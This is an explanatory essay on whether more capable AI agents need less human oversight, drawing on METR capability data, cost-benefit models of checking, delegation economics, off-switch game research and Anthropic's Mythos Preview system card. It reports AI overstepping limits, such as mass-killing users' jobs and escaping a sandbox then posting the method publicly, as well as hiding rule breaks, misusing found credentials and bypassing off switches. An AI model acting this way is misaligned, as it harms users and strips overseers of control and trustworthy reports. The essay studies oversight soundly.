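# Whether More Capable AI Models Need Less Human Oversight

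## What human oversight of AI systems consists of

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to approve, watch, audit or stop what the system does. It became a pressing practical matter once AI models began to work as agents, which act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have acted on it. Oversight takes time and slows the work down, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much to use. Many people conclude that models need less oversight as they improve and make fewer mistakes on familiar work. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "oversight" and "improvement", which people use loosely.

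### What an overseer can do

An engineer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to fix a bug that refunds some customers the wrong amount. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats this loop until it finishes or needs a person's input. Here, the agent would read the payment code, edit a few files, run the tests, edit again, and then install the new version on the servers that customers use.

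The engineer can approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's products let a user set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the agent might read any file freely but need approval before it acts on the live servers. A long job can produce dozens of these requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its Plan Mode asks for a single approval of the whole plan at the start. This takes less of the engineer's time, but the engineer is approving a description of the change before there is any code to read. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) also warns of systems that include a person only as a formality, with no real provision for that person to decide otherwise.

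An engineer can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. This helps only if the engineer understands what is happening and can react before the damage occurs. Manheim and Homewood doubt that it helps much with code, because even the people developing a complex system often miss the effects of a change to it. Automated tests and formal guarantees (mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification) can check such changes, but a person watching in real time mostly can't.

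A week later, an auditor can go through the agent's log and compare refunds with orders. This is too late to help customers already affected by errors, but the auditor has time and can see real outcomes. The audit's value depends on the detection rate, the share of harmful errors that a check catches. Manheim and Homewood point out that another round of review may catch an error the auditor missed through a slip, but more review of the same sort won't help if the auditor lacks the understanding to recognise that type of error.

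Finally, the company can stop the agent partway through, or undo its changes by restoring the old version of the software. Restoring the code may take minutes, but it does not bring back money the shop has already paid out, and somebody has to notice the problem first.

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures that people put in place before or during an action, and "oversight" for policy, monitoring and review afterwards. Most writing on AI uses "oversight" for both, which is convenient when asking how much human work an agent needs. The distinction still matters, because an auditor who finds a fault in the refund code prevents nothing unless somebody has the power to change the code or halt the agent.

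### Capability, reliability, alignment and autonomy

Suppose the company switches to a newer agent that everyone describes as better. "Better" could mean several things, and each would affect the engineer differently.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, as shown by tests and completed tasks. A company might replace an agent that can fix refund code with one that can also move the entire customer database to another system. The new agent may still botch one refund fix in twenty, but it could now also lose every customer record at once, so its worst possible mistake is more serious.

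Reliability is how consistently a model succeeds at tasks it is able to do. An update might cut the share of refund fixes that an agent botches from one in twenty to one in two hundred without enabling it to do any new jobs. When people say a model needs less checking, they usually have this kind of improvement in mind.

Alignment is how closely a model's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Two agents can write equally good refund code equally often but differ in alignment. If both lack access to a server, one might stop to ask, while the other uses an administrator's password it finds in an old file. A test that grades only the finished code would score them the same.

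Autonomy is how much the deployer lets a system do without a person's approval. The engineer can raise it in a few seconds by switching a setting from "needs approval" to "always allow", and the model is the same before and after. (How much autonomy people in fact grant depends on habit and rules as well as on the model.)

These examples are simplified. Training a new model usually changes its capability, reliability and alignment together, so if complaints fall after an upgrade, the developer cannot tell from that alone which change was responsible.

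### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Handing over work without checking it requires trust, which researchers studied in organisations long before AI agents existed. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) considered companies moving to self-directed teams, where managers could no longer observe employees directly and had to rely on trust instead of supervision. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". An engineer who understands every line an agent writes and can undo any change it makes is hardly vulnerable, so hardly needs to trust the agent, but needs to trust it more as those checks are removed.

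Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to three factors: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so someone trusted with technical analysis may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted person seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable.

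Ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee considering a mentor. A mentor who knows the profession and the company's politics could help the employee but might not. Even an able mentor of known integrity might have no attachment to the employee, and might use a confessed mistake for the company's benefit. A kind mentor without ability could do real damage by telling the wrong people about the mistake. Predictability is not enough for trust either, since employees do not bring bad news to a boss who always punishes the person who delivers it.

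The trust model describes relations with a party that seems to act with a will of its own, so applying it to software is an analogy, though a helpful one even if an agent cannot wish anybody well. Benevolence and integrity together cover roughly what alignment covers for AI, namely whose interests the agent's conduct serves and whether it keeps to the rules when they get in the way. The agent that borrowed the administrator's password had plenty of ability. A capability score measures only ability, and only in the domain of the test, so a company that loosens an agent's permissions because of its score is assuming that the agent also has benevolence, integrity, and ability in other domains.

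### Four claims about needing less oversight

Somebody who says that better models need less oversight may be making any of these claims:

1. Each action needs less checking.
2. The total amount of supervision can fall.
3. Other AI systems can replace people as overseers.
4. People can no longer check the work usefully.

It is easy to confuse how much checking each action needs with how much an AI agent needs in total, and the total can rise while the amount per action falls. Suppose an engineer used to review 20 of an agent's changes a week at 15 minutes each, which took five hours. A new agent is more reliable, so five minutes per change is now enough. But the new agent is also fast and the company gives it more to do, so it makes 100 changes a week, and reviewing them takes more than eight hours.

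The time spent on each problem may also change. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a main contributor to its best-known study expects that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways and require more labour per intervention. The number of interventions is therefore a poor guide to the total labour of supervision.

If a second model reviews the 100 changes instead, the engineer spends fewer hours on review, but the total amount of supervision does not necessarily fall. Whether the second model can be trusted to do the review is a separate question.

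If people can no longer usefully check an AI system's work, oversight has become harder but no less necessary. Suppose the refund code has become so intricate that the engineer's review catches almost nothing. Dropping the review would then lose almost nothing, but the code is still as likely to be wrong as before, and the same amount of money is at stake. The company has to find another check, perhaps by trying new code on a small share of refunds first, or else knowingly accept the risk.

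An improvement in a model can change the chance of harm, the size of the harm, the chance that a check catches it, or the resources needed for checking. One of these can improve while another gets worse, so when a model is called "better", it helps to ask which of them has changed.

### How capable models are now

The most quoted measure of the progress behind these claims is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues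 (2026) report a faster doubling, about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method used before that update. Skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. (Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.) An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ is

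$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage. People often misread it as how long an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The person in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

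The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, turning a 27-hour horizon into about 12 hours or about 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

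A horizon measured at 50% success is a poor guide for an engineer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work. If $\beta = 1$ in the formula, a value chosen only for illustration, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours and 99% of tasks that take about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is unreliable because, according to METR's January note, measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faults in the tasks themselves. Yet according to the same note, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace, so the 99% horizon should lengthen too, whatever its true value is now.

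An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. An engineer who knew in advance which tasks the agent always gets right could leave it to do those alone, but the horizon doesn't identify them. Every failure also counts the same toward the horizon, whether the program crashes visibly or issues the wrong refunds unnoticed for a month.

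Success on test tasks can also differ from success in ordinary work. On the same illustrative curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Success rates varied widely, from 79% on checks of training runs to about 25% on complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. The models and tasks differ from METR's, so the figures don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's would matter more to an overseer.

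In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that METR-style estimates of time horizons at 80% success are 33 times the horizon OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred those estimates from scores on a different index, but other evidence is consistent with the estimates being too high for real work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and in one of them models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities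 index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

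## The argument for less supervision and the conditions under which it holds

A model can fall short of the standard for a human employee and still need less supervision than the model before it. The usual argument for supervising better models less goes like this:

1. More capable models make fewer mistakes.
2. They have a better understanding of what people want.
3. Human checks are slow, and the people who make them add errors of their own.
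4. People should therefore supervise models less as the models become more capable.

The first premise is that more capable agents make fewer errors. If an agent gets one change in 500 wrong instead of one in 50, a reviewer reads just as much code to find a tenth as many errors. The second is that more capable agents misunderstand fewer instructions. If an engineer asks a weak agent to make the tests pass, it might not realise that deleting them is unacceptable, whereas a better agent would at least know that.

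The third premise matters more as the first comes true. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad changes but rejects 2% of good ones. Out of 1,000 changes by an agent that errs 2% of the time, the reviewer rejects 16 bad changes and about 20 good ones. If the agent errs only 0.2% of the time, the reviewer rejects one or two bad changes and still rejects about 20 good ones, so more than 90% of the rejections are mistakes. These figures are invented, but any reviewer with a fixed rate of false alarms will eventually be wrong in most disagreements if the agent keeps improving at the same work.

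Some programmers already act on this argument. When the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, he described accepting every change a model proposed without reading it, which he thought was possible because the models were getting so good. He had throwaway weekend projects in mind, where a mistake does little harm.

The second premise is the weakest, because understanding what someone wants is different from acting on it. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, such understanding is a kind of ability, not benevolence or integrity. People who expect "alignment by default" think that ordinary training will give models good aims as well as understanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, however, has argued that a system with bad aims might behave well only while it is weak.

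### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a chance $p$ of containing a harmful error, and an error that gets through causes a loss $L$. A check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of harmful errors. Without the check, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, the company pays $c$ and still expects to lose $p(1-d)L$ to the errors that the check misses. The check is therefore worthwhile when

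$$p \times d \times L > c$$

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. At the online shop, an engineer's review might cost $20. The table applies the rule to an old agent that fixes refund code, a more reliable new agent doing the same work, and the new agent after the company also lets it move customer databases.

| Agent and work | $p$ | $d$ | $L$ | Loss prevented per check | Worth $20? |
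|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, refund fixes | 2% | 0.8 | $5,000 | $80 | Yes |
| New agent, refund fixes | 0.2% | 0.8 | $5,000 | $8 | No |
| New agent, database moves | 0.2% | 0.5 | $100,000 | $100 | Yes |

The argument for less supervision holds for refund fixes, and the engineer should stop reviewing them. But companies buy better agents partly to give them harder work. A botched database move costs 20 times as much as a botched refund fix, so review is worthwhile again even though the engineer is less likely to spot the mistake.

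The break-even error rate, $c/(dL)$, is 0.5% for refund fixes but only 0.04%, or one in 2,500, for database moves. The new agent would have to become five times more reliable before the engineer could stop checking its database moves. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the agent errs no more often on the harder work.

Even when the company is right to stop checking, total harm can rise. If the old agent makes 1,000 refund fixes, 20 contain harmful errors. The engineer checks every fix but misses four of the errors, so the expected loss is $20,000. The new agent is faster, so the company has it make 100,000 fixes. About 200 contain harmful errors that nobody catches, so the expected loss is $1,000,000.

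The company has followed the rule correctly, since checking all 100,000 fixes would cost $2,000,000 and prevent only $800,000 of losses. The cost per fix, counting both review and errors, has also fallen from $40 to $10. But total harm is 50 times what it was before, and if customers bear some of it, a company that counts only its own losses sets $L$ too low.

The rule also uses average losses, so it doesn't account for errors that happen together. If all 200 errors come from one misunderstanding about foreign currencies, they could happen in the same week and bankrupt a shop with $500,000 in the bank. The new agent might be worth having at an average loss of $10 per fix but still be too dangerous to run without a daily limit on its payouts.

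The rule determines only whether to make a particular check, not whether to use the agent. If the engineer caught only 5% of faulty database moves, a $20 check would prevent an average of $10 in losses and would not be worth making, but each move would still carry an expected loss of $200. The company should let the agent make the move only if the move is worth more than $200.

Finally, the rule treats $p$ as a fixed property of the agent. This assumption is reasonable for slips, which are about as common whether or not anyone is looking. It fails if the agent behaves worse when it expects no check, because then the error rate the engineer measured under supervision underestimates the agent's error rate when unsupervised.

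### How much to spend on each check

Engineers can choose how closely to check a change, from skimming it for two minutes to spending a day tracing its effects. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* is an essay about making this choice when supervising very capable AI systems. It considers a case in which people could understand any single AI action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for that. This case is more ordinary than the one often discussed, in which an action is so subtle that no human could understand it. With so many actions to check, developers have to set an oversight budget for each one, such as an amount of human labour, and this budget determines how subtle a problem they can catch.

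A simple model shows how the budget might change after an upgrade. Suppose that spending $c$ on a check gives a detection rate of $1 - e^{-c/k}$, where a larger $k$ means that the work is harder to check. The sum of the review cost and the expected loss is then smallest at

$$c^* = k \ln\left(\frac{pL}{k}\right)$$

or at zero if $pL$ is less than $k$. With $k$ set so that $20 buys the detection rates in the table, the best budget is about $26 for each of the old agent's refund fixes, nothing for the new agent's, and $56 for each of its database moves. At $56 the engineer catches about 86% of the faulty moves instead of half. Real detection rates won't follow this curve exactly, and for some faults no affordable amount of reading will help. But the example shows why one upgrade can justify both dropping review of old work and more than doubling the effort spent on each piece of new work.

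The essay makes a similar point about training, where people's judgments of a model's actions teach it how to behave. If more powerful models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to collect far fewer judgments and spend much more on each, which would make oversight less frequent but more thorough.

The essay also distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. A team may be unable to afford enough reviews, or its reviews may arrive too late, leaving agents idle. The second problem gets worse with faster agents, because an hour's delay holds up more work. This supports the argument's third premise, but it is also a reason to hire more reviewers or to have agents continue with harmless tasks while they wait.

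The rule leaves out some of the value of a check. *Supervising unreliable experts*, a personal essay, compares AI oversight with how organisations manage skilled but fallible people through peer review, reporting lines and retrospectives (meetings that look back on finished work). Besides catching mistakes, these practices teach supervisors enough about the work to ask good questions, and a supervisor who gets too far from the work will eventually make poor decisions. An engineer who stops reading refund code because each review saves only $8 may find a year later that $d$ has fallen for the database work too.

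### Delegating to someone who knows more

If an agent knows much more than its supervisor, the supervisor may be unable to recognise the agent's errors, and has to decide how much choice to give it. Economists study this as a problem between a principal, who has the authority to decide, and an agent, usually a person or an organisation, who is better informed but wants something slightly different. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out the standard model, which comes from the economist Bengt Holmström.

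Suppose a company needs to rent between 0 and 100 servers next month. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the agent knows it. The agent always prefers to rent a fixed number of servers more than that. This bias is $b$, measured on a scale where 100 servers equals 1. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the number rented and the right number.

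If the agent decides, the choice is always off by $b$, so the loss is $b^2$. If the company decides without the agent's information, its best choice is 50 servers, and its expected loss is

$$\int_0^1 \left(t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dt = \frac{1}{12}$$

Delegating is better when $b^2 < 1/12$, or when $b$ is below about 0.289. An agent that always rents 10 servers too many causes a loss of 0.01, much less than the 0.083 from guessing. An agent that always rents 30 too many causes a loss of 0.09, so the company would do slightly better to guess.

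This supports the argument for less supervision in one respect. If the right number could lie anywhere in a range $w$ times as wide, the loss from guessing would be $w^2/12$, and the company should tolerate a bias of up to $0.289w$. So the less the company knows compared with the agent, the stronger its reason to delegate, provided that the agent's bias does not grow too. If the range and the bias both double, the better choice stays the same, but if the bias grows faster than the range, delegating can become a mistake. Greater capability widens the knowledge gap, but the bias is an input to the model. For an AI agent, the bias is a matter of alignment, and developers have to measure it separately.

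The company can also let the agent decide within limits. In Holmström's model, it is best to let the agent choose freely up to a ceiling of $1-b$, which falls as the bias $b$ grows. The expected loss drops to $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$, and delegation is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5. For the agent that rents 30 servers too many, a ceiling of 70 cuts the loss from 0.09 to 0.054, so delegating now beats guessing. A spending limit on an AI agent works much the same way, and the company can enforce one without understanding each purchase.

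Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with asking that agent for advice and then deciding. Dessein finds that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A principal who knows little may block good proposals, and an agent that expects this may propose whatever the principal will approve.

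An approval prompt gives a user this kind of veto, so Dessein's result is probably the best support economics offers for switching such prompts off. But it applies to a user who knows roughly how far the agent's aims differ from their own. If a badly misaligned model could look the same as a slightly misaligned one, the user can't tell whether the exception for extreme conflicts applies.

A more expert agent can also be worse for the principal, even if its bias is the same. Anesi and Seidmann compare an expert with an "amateur" who cannot tell certain situations apart. When the bias is intermediate and there are at least four possible situations, the principal does better with some amateur than with the expert. Roughly, the expert can use its finer knowledge to pick a slightly higher option whenever it prefers one, so the principal has to offer it a more awkward set of options. The expert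 is the better choice when the bias is very small, because it would do almost exactly what the principal wants, and delegating to either is pointless when the bias is very large.

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) studies advisers who might betray their ruler. A competent vizier is better at distinguishing among potential plotters, and is therefore a more dangerous subordinate. Rulers, especially weak ones, respond by choosing mediocre but loyal viziers. Threats of punishment have limited use because only a ruler who survives a plot can punish anyone for it. AI models may have nothing like a vizier's ambitions, in which case the analogy fails. If some do have aims that conflict with their developers', greater skill would increase the damage they could do, and a later audit would help only if people could still act on its findings.

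### When an AI system should defer to a person

Delegation theory starts with an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. Some computer scientists have instead considered a machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is, and asked whether it would accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives such a robot three options: act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off.

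Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ on average. A rational human who knows their own preferences would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

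Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Waiting is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 50 = 6.2$, which is still better than the 4 from acting at once. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting only 7.82. The robot should then bypass the off switch for the human's benefit. The checking rule gives the same answer once it allows for false alarms, because the human would prevent an average loss of 0.4 but block good actions worth about 2 on average.

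Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which would be irresponsible to offer its passenger an off switch. They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

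$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the human allows an action of value $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices track the value of the action closely. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the off switch went off at random. A more capable robot that has learned more about the human has a smaller $\sigma^2$, so it gains less by asking.

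However, $\sigma^2$ measures the robot's own uncertainty, and a robot can be confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also find that making a robot more willing to wait sacrifices more value when it has more actions to choose from, so keeping AI systems open to correction may sacrifice more value as their decisions become more complex.

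In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

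| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0, whose worst outcome is mild, without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which could crash the computer. The best arrangement therefore includes actions that the user has no chance to stop, even though both parties want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational.

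Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask, while a human who knows everything the assistant knows can safely make every decision. The first result applies to a real assistant only if it knows the human's preferences as well as the technical facts. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, make the best assistant ask less often, as can letting the two exchange a limited amount of information. A company therefore can't assume that training its reviewers better will make a well-designed agent consult them more.

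Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a series of orders instead of a single decision. The human sometimes gives a bad order, and the robot infers the human's preferences from the orders so far. Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage at step $n$ as the extra value it produces by acting on its own judgment:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)]$$

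Here $s_n$ is the situation, $a_n$ is the robot's action, $o_n$ is the human's order and $R$ is the value to the human. They prove that the best possible robot, if it has a correct model of the human, never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. This gives the third premise of the argument a formal basis. In their simulations, the robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right. When the human is less rational, the advantage is eventually larger but takes longer to appear, because bad orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

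The advantage can become a disadvantage if the robot's model of the human's preferences leaves something out. For example, a car might judge routes only by time and fuel, while its passenger gets carsick and keeps ordering it onto a slower, straighter road. Because its model doesn't include carsickness, the car would treat these orders as mistakes and override them. In the simulations, a robot could do worse than one that always obeyed if its model lacked some features of the human's preferences, but it still did better if its model had extra, irrelevant features.

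Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to detect when a robot's model of human preferences is missing features. The robot first obeys every order (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether each would make sense under some set of preferences it can represent. If too many don't, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

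A more serious fault can survive this kind of learning. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. It gives the robot a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function (the formula it uses to score outcomes). The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. If $\theta$ is 1, the risky action is worth $-50$ to the human. A robot with the sign error scores the risky action as $2 + 52\theta$ instead, which is higher than 1 for either value of $\theta$.

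The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as it should be under the theory, but nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change what it does. It takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if told to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the expected value is negative however well the human plays.

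Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction solves the problem in this version. The human orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. If the robot can find a way around the off switch, the value becomes negative again. Carey argues that developers should aim for systems that shut down on command as long as one small, verified part works, instead of relying on the whole reward function and all the robot's prior beliefs to be correct. Learning more therefore reduces a model's need for correction only if the uncertainty it resolves includes whatever is actually wrong with the model.

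### When less oversight is provably safe

*The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati (2025), comes closest to a proof that less supervision can be safe. At each step, an agent either acts (called "play") or asks, while a human chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees at the same step. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent work in which people cannot practically force an intervention.

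Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off. The first condition is that the game has a potential function, a single quantity $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. The human's payoff is then

$$V_H = \Phi + U_H$$

where $U_H$ depends on what the agent does but not on what the human does. The second, the "ask-burden" condition, is that $U_H$ does not fall when the agent stops asking.

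The proof is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, $\Phi$ must have risen by the amount of the gain. The human's payoff changes by that same amount plus the change in $U_H$, which is zero or positive, so the human doesn't lose.

Most of the safety comes from the conditions. The first can fail if the agent privately values something the human doesn't, such as a high score on a faulty measure. The second may fail if people benefit from being asked questions, as when a supervisor stays competent by seeing the agent's difficult cases.

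A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if the two have any completely safe way of working together, then one such way uses the least oversight, and neither can safely reduce the penalties further by changing its own behaviour. The result is useful, but it requires a designer who can specify which actions are unsafe and an agent that actually pursues the shared reward.

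Small departures from shared rewards weaken the guarantee considerably. If each party's reward differs from the shared one by up to $\kappa$ at each step, an agent that gains by acting alone may cost the human up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the bound is 40. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments 0.1 is the cost of asking a single question, and the penalty for an unsafe move is 50. (This is the most the human could lose under the theorem, and the actual loss may be much smaller.)

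In that experiment, an agent learned a route across a grid, and the designers then added lava. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. After training, the agent no longer entered the lava, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% of steps to 28%. So even a supervisor much worse than the agent at the task can keep it safe, as long as they can recognise danger and the agent asks at the right moments.

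Overman and Bayati then built 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, with a language model playing the human. In scenarios held out from training, the assistant learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and only 3.9% of safe ones. Reduced oversight worked very well here, but the designers had already marked which points were risky and attached penalties to them, and whenever the assistant asked and the human oversaw, the resulting step was safe. In terms of the checking rule, the detection rate was 1, and the training signal reflected the true chance and size of the harm. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

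## Whether more capable models behave better

The assistant in Overman and Bayati's experiment behaved well because its designers had trained it to ask before risky steps. People who want less oversight of more capable models often rely on the broader assumption that a model's conduct improves with its capability. Anthropic's Claude models offer a way to test this, because the company released several in quick succession in 2026 and publishes a long report called a system card with each one. Anthropic is evaluating its own models, but the cards include many unflattering results, some from outside testers.

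### The best-behaved model and the riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was far more capable than its earlier models, particularly at software engineering and cybersecurity. In the system card, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released "by a significant margin". It also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any so far.

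The praise is based on test results. Attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour fell by more than half. In one test, the model had to finish a difficult task in a simulated company system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask, where a destructive shortcut would be tempting. It took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. No earlier Claude model in the comparison did as well on either measure.

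Anthropic explains the risk by comparing two mountaineering guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide has the skill to take them to the most dangerous places.

The card applies this to AI in three ways. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request. It often uses methods an ordinary user would not expect, so a casual check catches less. And because it works well with more freedom, people give it more access and watch it less closely. In the checking rule, the loss $L$ rises and the detection rate $d$ falls, while people make fewer checks. Suppose a new agent errs a tenth as often as the old one, but each error does ten times as much damage and a reviewer catches 40% of errors instead of 80%. The lower error rate and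 the greater damage cancel out, but the reviewer now misses 60% of errors instead of 20%, so the expected loss per task triples.

Anthropic's staff saw something like this while using early versions of Mythos Preview. They recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with versions before the final one. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from an isolated computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. The model broke a rule and tried to hide that it had done so in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

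Anthropic's testing had not prepared it for these incidents. Because the model was so much more capable, the company had introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before staff could use it as an agent. Those tests found no evidence of coherent bad goals, and the team recommended going ahead. In tests that isolated the model's choices, every version scored as less risky than Opus 4.6. But Anthropic struggled to reproduce, in its automated tests, the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. It attributes the higher rate of incidents to the model's wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in the early versions.

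Anthropic then changed the model's training several times to discourage this behaviour. It has not seen the final version do anything as severe, although that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. So the released model behaves well partly because people were monitoring earlier versions. A company that assumed a more capable model would behave well on its own, and stopped monitoring it, would have missed the incidents that led to the retraining.

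### The models that followed

In Anthropic's rankings of its next few models, the most capable model to date was not always the best behaved. If capability itself improved conduct, each model that set a new high in capability should also have set one in conduct.

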